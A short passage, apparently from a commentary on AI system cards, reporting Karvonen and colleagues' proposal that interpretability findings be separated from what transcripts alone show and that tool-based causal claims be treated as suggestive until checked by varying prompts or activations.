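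Most case studies in system cards also lack a comparison with someone who has only read the transcript, so readers cannot tell how much the tool added. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that future cards separate what was visible in the transcript from what only the tool revealed. They would treat any causal claim based on a tool's output as suggestive, and check it where possible by changing the prompt or the activations, until the tools do better on tests like theirs.
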